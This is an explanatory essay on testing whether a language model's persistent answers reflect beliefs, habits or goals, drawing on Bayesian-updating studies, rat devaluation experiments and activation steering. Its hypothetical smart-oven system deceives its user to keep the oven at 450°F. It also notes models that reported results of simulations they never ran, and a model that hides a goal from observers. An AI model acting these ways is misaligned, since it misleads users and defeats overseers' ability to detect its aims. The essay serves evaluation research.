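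Every model overreacted by this measure. The open model Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so when it quadrupled the odds of a hypothesis, the outcomes justified raising them by only about a fifth. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities, one of their Ibis0 models, had a slope of 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. Random variation between answers exaggerates the overreaction of models that write out their probabilities, but it can't explain all of it. Another Ibis0 model computes its probability directly, with no random variation, and its slope was still 0.41.

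The Ibis0 version with the best slope did not change its probability at all after 68% of the new results. A tester who showed it one result and checked for a change would usually have recorded persistence, even though its updates were closer to the right size than any other model's. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth over 16 results, by 4.4 decibans on average, but made the least accurate forecasts. On the drug data, the size of its updates had almost no relation to how relevant experts considered the evidence (a rank correlation of 0.07, against 0.22 for Ibis0).

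### Order and combination

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the order of evidence changes a model's conclusion. They placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones. In the Ibis0 version that computes its probability directly, the result counted for 1.0 deciban more when it came first, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 56%. In Claude Opus 5, it counted for 0.3 decibans less when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Models that reasoned before answering gave less extra weight to a result that came first.

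The researchers also checked whether the effects of two pieces of evidence add up when a model sees both. They paired a supporting result with an opposing result of equal size, then measured how far each moved the model separately and how far the two moved it together. If the first moves the model by +6 decibans and the second by −5, the pair should move it by +1. Qwen3 without reasoning missed the sum by 7.5 decibans, Qwen3 with reasoning by 2.9, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3.

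A careful reasoner might fail this check for good reasons. Decibans add only when two results are independent given the hypothesis, and a reader who sees similar experiments give opposite results may reasonably start to doubt both. A model whose probability never changes also passes both checks, because the order of the evidence makes no difference and the separate effects add up to zero. Consistency is therefore a sign of a responsive belief only if the model's probability also changes with the evidence.

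### How far a belief should move

The prescribed update depends on how much the model trusts the source. In the worked example, the probability should rise to 0.5 if the model accepts that the source is right 80% of the time, but only to 0.27 if it has reason to think the true figure is 60%. A tester who didn't know about the lower figure would wrongly record the second update as much too small.

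Atwell and colleagues solved this problem by using the model's own estimates, but by that measure a model that treats nothing as evidence has no Bayesian error. If Gemini 3 estimated that Karpathy was just as likely to show it those articles in any other year, their likelihood ratio was 1, and keeping its answer was coherent.

Igoe and colleagues compared updates with outcomes, a method that doesn't depend on whether the model trusts the source. The tester must know the truth of many claims, and the method measures how well a model updates across all of them. It can't show whether a single answer stayed the same because the model distrusts the source or because no evidence would change the state behind it.

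Sobel and Copp's dilemma about the introduced state therefore returns, because the tester has to know what the model takes to be evidence. The tester can partly solve this by checking how the model treats the same source on other subjects. If the source's reports reliably change the model's answers about chemistry, geography and sport, but not its answer about p, the tester has some reason to think the cause is the state behind that answer and not general distrust of the source. But the model might still trust the source less on the subject of p.

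The prescribed update can also depend on how much evidence already supports a belief. Li and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that has landed heads once in two tosses and another that has landed heads 20 times in 40. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. After one more head, it should rise to 0.6 for the first coin but only to about 0.51 for the second. Two models could therefore assign the same probability, receive the same evidence and correctly update by very different amounts.

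Li and colleagues measured this firmness in nine open models by working out how many new tosses a belief was worth. A belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64, but it was worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the figure was between 58 and 67 in either format. The format of the evidence should make no difference, but it can make a model look stubborn or easily swayed.

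### What the stated numbers express

A model's stated probability may not match any state inside it. Atwell and colleagues accept this and treat these probabilities as "behavioral commitments", which are worth checking for consistency regardless of what produces them. That is enough to measure sycophancy, but a tester who wants to identify a belief needs them to reflect what the model believes.

The probabilities a model states can be more consistent within a single chat than across separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for sets of probabilities that would guarantee a loss to anyone who bet on them. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, three models usually made mistakes of this kind in more than half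 of the cases. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

A tester might therefore prefer to ask for both probabilities in one chat. But this could hide the model's response to the evidence, since Huang and Zhang found that models tend to keep an earlier answer when it is in the chat. Asking both ways would show how much the choice matters.

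Correct numbers can also come from calculation. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, and asked them to identify a protein from experimental results. The models updated poorly without reasoning, but modern models that reasoned came very close to the exact answers in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, the models tended to report results from simulations they had not run, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code.

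These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule. But a model that reads "0.2" and "80%" in the worked example could calculate that the probability should be 0.5 without coming to believe it, as a student could. A better test leaves out the figures and uses evidence that the model has to weigh for itself. Such updating may not depend on assistant training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured it in models that had only been pre-trained, and found that the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with Bayes' rule.

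### When nothing moves the answer

Testers need to check a flat response, in which the probability stays the same whatever the evidence, before drawing conclusions, because the evidence may have been too weak for a change to show. If a model gives p a probability of 0.001, hearing p from a source that is right 80% of the time should raise it only to about 0.004, and a model that answers in whole percentages can't express the difference.

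A model may also appear to ignore evidence because of the question it is asked. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a source's figure for the probability that a coin would land heads, then showed it 16 tosses. The model kept to the source's figure when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, but revised it when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Both answers should reflect the same probability, so a tester who had asked only the first question would have wrongly concluded that the model was ignoring the evidence.

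Suppose the model's response doesn't change even though the evidence is strong, the model relies on the same sources elsewhere, and several different questions give the same result. This rules out a responsive belief, but it doesn't show that the state is a goal, because a stubborn belief or an entrenched disposition would also leave the response unchanged.

A tester might start by assigning a probability of 40% to a responsive belief, 30% to a stubborn belief, 20% to an entrenched disposition and 10% to a goal. If the state does not change at all under counter-evidence, the tester can rule out a responsive belief, but the other three possibilities stay in the same proportions. The probability of a goal rises from 10% to about 17%, and that of a stubborn belief from 30% to 50%. Stronger counter-evidence would not change these figures if none of the three remaining states responds to it.

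## Testing what a state does in action

Stubborn beliefs, entrenched dispositions and goals can all make a model keep its answer despite counter-evidence, but they should lead to different actions. Only a goal disposes a system to bring something about, and persistence tests don't measure this half of Smith's formulation. Animal psychologists have long tested for this disposition through behavior, since animals can't report what they believe or want.

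### Two criteria from animal psychology

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their 1990 criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must come from a rational combination of a desire for some result and an instrumental belief (a belief about what the action causes). *GOALIATH*, a later paper on goal-directed behaviour, calls these the desire criterion and the belief criterion. In an experiment, the action must depend on both what the animal has learned about cause and effect and how much it currently values the result.

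Heyes and Dickinson argue that without such criteria, people will find beliefs and desires everywhere, even in a sunflower that turns towards the light. Evolution has fitted animals so closely to their usual surroundings that their behaviour there can look rational even when no belief or desire causes it. Experimenters therefore have to create situations in which actions have unusual consequences. The same advice seems sound for language models. They learned from text written by people with goals, so their ordinary output will tend to look purposeful whether or not a goal produces it.

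One test of the belief criterion breaks the link between the action and its result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then supply the same food whether or not it presses. Animals usually press less after this, which suggests that they had learned that pressing produced the food.

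Pigeons can fail a harsher version of this test. Heyes and Dickinson describe a bird that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The bird gradually stopped pecking, so it got food again, and then it resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might get food often enough to go on believing that their approach brings it. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon got food only when it didn't peck, and that getting food made it start pecking again. A bird acting on a belief about the effects of pecking should have learned not to peck.

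### Making the outcome worthless

The usual test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make an outcome worthless to an animal and see whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson reported a classic demonstration in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food without requiring a press. Some rats then learned to associate the lever food with illness, while others learned to associate the second food with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the lever food pressed less than the others.

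Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing it brought food they now disliked. They had to combine what they had learned earlier about the lever with what they had learned since about the food.

Researchers can also devalue a reward without using illness. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a version in which rats learn, in separate sessions, to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The rats then eat or drink as much as they like of one of the two. When they are offered both levers for the first time, again with no reward, they mostly press the lever that had produced the other one.

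Some rats don't adjust when a reward loses its value. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats had learned to press a particular lever in response to each signal. When no sugar pellets came, rats with an aversion to them pressed as much as the others and still chose the right lever for each signal. They pressed less than the others once the pellets returned, so they did dislike the pellets, but their earlier pressing had not depended on how much they liked them. Such pressing is a habit, the animal counterpart of an entrenched disposition. Habits often come from long practice. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt to such a change, while overtrained rats carry on as before.

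In this test, persistence therefore indicates a habit rather than a goal. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit, while a rat that stops was pressing to get the food. Assuming only that goals persist would lead a tester to misclassify both rats.

However, sensitivity to value isn't enough by itself. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats that, after being given the drug MK-801, responded to a change in the value of their reward but seemed poor at responding to a change in what their actions caused. Signals may have drawn them to the food. Rats also poke their noses into a food tray less often once the food has lost its value, and that kind of approach needn't involve any belief about what it achieves.

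A negative result can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter might switch rats from hunger to thirst, expecting them to work harder for sugar solution, and wrongly conclude from unchanged behaviour that the rats had no desire for it. The switch affects how rats work only if they have previously tried the rewards while thirsty. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* similarly found that well-fed rats pressed less for pellets only if they had already eaten some while well fed.

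The devaluation may also be too weak. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses a study in which smokers smoked a cigarette before the test. Afterwards they worked less for cigarettes, but cues for cigarettes influenced them just as much. The cues' influence could be a habit, but smokers know that they will soon want another cigarette, so a cigarette was probably still worth having.

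### Four manipulations for a model with tools

Testers can run similar experiments on a model that can act through tools and read the results. If they suspect that the model has a goal, they can vary four things.

1. **Report that the end is already achieved.** A system that was acting for that end should stop, or at most check the report.
2. **Block the usual route.** It should look for another way to the same end.
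3. **Devalue the outcome.** It should stop working for an outcome that has lost its value to it.
4. **Change the causal facts.** If the action now has a different effect, it should switch to whichever action brings about the end.

Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F. In a thought experiment based on this claim, three systems each control a smart oven. All three say "450°F" when asked about cakes, and keep saying it when someone argues against it. The first believes that cakes come out best at 450°F and wants to help its user. The second has the goal that ovens be set to 450°F. The third has only an entrenched disposition to produce the number. The table gives predictions, not experimental results.

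| What changes | Belief about cakes | Goal about oven settings | Entrenched disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants dried apples instead of a cake | Chooses a low temperature | Keeps steering towards 450°F | Repeats 450°F |
| The oven already shows 450°F | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Sends the command again |
| The oven rejects the command | Finds another way to bake the cake | Finds another way to get the setting to 450°F | Repeats the command |
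| The oven runs 100°F hotter than its setting | Sets it to 350°F | Sets it to 450°F | Sets it to 450°F |

The request for dried apples removes the reason to bake a cake. The system with the belief used 450°F only to make a good cake, so it changes the setting but keeps its belief about cakes. The system with the goal has to get around the request. It might recommend pizza, claim that apples dry best in a very hot oven, or agree to a low temperature and turn the oven up later. The third system produces the number and adjusts nothing else. It doesn't propose another dish or try another way if the command fails.

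In the last row, the believer sets the oven to 350°F *because* it believes in 450°F. A tester who watched only the setting would conclude that it had given up its belief. The second system's choice also depends on exactly what it wants. If its goal were about the heat inside the oven rather than the setting, it too would choose 350°F, and the tester would need the dried apples to tell it from the believer. Rajcic and Søgaard raised this difficulty about how finely to describe a goal.

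Observations like these can separate goals from beliefs when further counter-evidence cannot. In the earlier example, an answer that stayed the same despite all the counter-evidence had about a 17% chance of expressing a goal. Suppose the user now asks for dried apples, and the system looks for other ways to get the oven to 450°F. If a system with the goal would do this 80% of the time, and one with a stubborn belief or an entrenched disposition would do it 5% of the time, the probability of a goal rises to about three quarters.

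### The nearest experiment on a language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model under the name of outcome devaluation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the closest experiment, which changed the causal facts. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move step by step through a grid to a target square. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs.

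The drop suggests that the agent had fetched the key mostly to open the door. But keys still attracted it when there was no door, and 75% of its inefficient moves in those grids went towards the key. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no interest in keys would do so in about half. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would be a habit from training, though a weak goal of collecting keys would produce much the same behaviour. Blocking the direct path to a useless key might help to distinguish the two, because only an agent that wanted the key should take a detour to reach it.

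The experiment is a weaker test than Adams and Dickinson's work with rats, because the agent could see the whole grid from the start and never had to combine earlier learning with new information. But it does illustrate how easily a false belief can be mistaken for a missing goal. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct where it represented the walls, the target and itself. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best available on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for the target but acting on a false belief about the grid.

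### When news is also an instruction

Devaluation is harder to carry out on a language model than on a rat. The obvious method is to tell the model that the outcome is worthless, but the model may treat this as a request. If a user writes "nobody needs the cake any more", the model may turn the oven off because it takes the sentence as a request to do so. A model that obeyed every request would pass the test even if it had been heating the oven out of habit. Failure is just as hard to interpret. If the model carries on baking, its behaviour might not depend on whether anyone needs the cake, or it might be following an earlier instruction to finish the job.

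A tester could instead let the model find out through its tools. Suppose the model can earn blue vouchers from one chore and green vouchers from another, and can exchange either kind for computing time. After some practice, it tries to spend a blue voucher and the shop's software returns a message that blue vouchers have expired. Nobody tells it to stop collecting them. The tester then offers both chores and withholds all vouchers until the test is over. If the model was working for computing time, it should now choose the chore that earns green vouchers. In a second set of runs, the green vouchers expire instead, so that a general reaction to bad news can't explain the preference, just as Adams and Dickinson made both groups of rats ill.

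This is also closer to how rats learn that a food has lost its value, which they often do only by eating it. But a tool result is still text in the model's context, and a model could treat "expired" as a warning to keep away from anything blue. To check for this, the shop could start to accept blue vouchers in exchange for green ones, which would make the blue chore worth doing again. A model that wants computing time should return to the chore, while one that has only learned to avoid blue should not.

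If the prompt tells the model to obtain as much computing time as possible, the test can show at most that the model is pursuing the goal it was assigned. To look for a goal of the model's own, the tester has to let the model choose what to collect, but the model may then have no stable preference to devalue.

### Steering an answer from inside

Researchers can also act directly on a model's internal state. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues did this for competing answers to a question in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026). In one example, the prompt cites the *Encyclopedia Britannica* for the false claim that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, a car made by Nissan, and then asks who manufactured it. The researchers let Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B reason before answering.

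To measure which answer was dominant, they copied activations from each step of the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, with a prompt that led it to put them into words. They counted how often "Nissan" and "Fiat" came out and took the difference. The model generally went on to give the answer that had dominated its reasoning. They then took activations that carried the losing answer and added them to the later reasoning. This shifted the odds between the two final answers the intended way in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction, compared with 50% by chance. These cases include ones where the odds shifted but the model still gave the same answer.

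This is good evidence that the representation helps cause the answer, whereas Smolin and Wilder's inferred degree of belief is only predictive. It is much weaker evidence about goals. The only action in the experiment is the answer, and saying "Fiat" does not make it true that Fiat made the car. The experiment has no outcome that the model could stop pursuing or reach by another route. A comparable study of goals would have to strengthen the representation of some result and test whether the model found different ways to reach it as circumstances changed.

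Dominance also may not measure belief. Gemma's score, which is positive when its original answer dominates, was 0.34 after a prompt that only mentioned a false answer and −0.35 after one that asserted it, so the score doesn't just reflect whether the false answer appears in the prompt. But instructions changed the score too. It was −0.01 with an instruction to trust its own knowledge over the user's, and −0.49 with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to defer to the user gives no evidence about a fact such as who made a car, so the measure may partly reflect the answer a model is preparing to give, whether or not the model believes it.

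### What behaviour leaves open

Even a complete set of behavioural tests can't identify a system's goals without some assumption about how well it pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for people, and their argument carries over to other agents. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The agent's policy π specifies what it does in every situation, so

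p(R) = π

An observer who sees only the policy π has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they use an "indifferent" planner, which ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner is in effect a formal description of an entrenched disposition.

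An oven controller that always chooses 450°F can be described in at least three ways. It may score 450°F highest and choose the best option, score 450°F lowest and choose the worst option, or choose without regard to its scores, in which case they could be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description. The indifferent planner needs little beyond the policy itself, so it is always among the simplest candidates. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives an agent with opposite preferences, identical behaviour and a description of about the same length. They also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a human is much longer than these degenerate ones because it has to spell out every bias. In one experiment, for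 example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An AI system with few biases might have a short, sensible description, but the reversed description would be about as short.

The theorem still applies even with further experiments, because π already includes what the agent would do under every manipulation a tester could try. Watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can reveal its preferences, but if the agent's rationality is unknown, some planner will fit each new result.

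Varied interventions can reveal a good deal about an agent's beliefs once we know its goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that someone has rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. An agent that kept the room warm through such changes would need a model of what each mechanism does. Levine also describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which states that if an agent does well across a wide enough range of interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of its environment.

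The method works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that treatment A cures only one form of a disease, with probability a, and treatment B cures only the other form, with probability b. The tester sets the chance α that a patient has the first form and tells the agent what it is. An agent that wants to cure the patient should switch from B to A when

αa = (1 − α)b

If the agent switches at an α of 0.4, a/b is 0.6/0.4, so it believes A is 1.5 times as effective as B. But this calculation assumes that the agent wants to cure people. An agent that wanted patients to stay ill and mistook each treatment for the other would make the same choices.

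People face the same ambiguity about each other and usually resolve it, because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and stress that observation alone can't supply them. A modest assumption about a model that controls an oven would be that it uses the same abilities for its own goals as for its user's. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that starts from a similar idea, measuring first what an agent can do and then how far it uses those abilities for a given task. If a model switches to a phone app whenever a user asks for 450°F and the oven rejects the command, but never uses the app unasked, the tester has some reason to doubt that the model wants ovens at 450°F. The assumption would fail for a model that was hiding this goal, because it would have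 a reason to avoid the app while anyone was watching.
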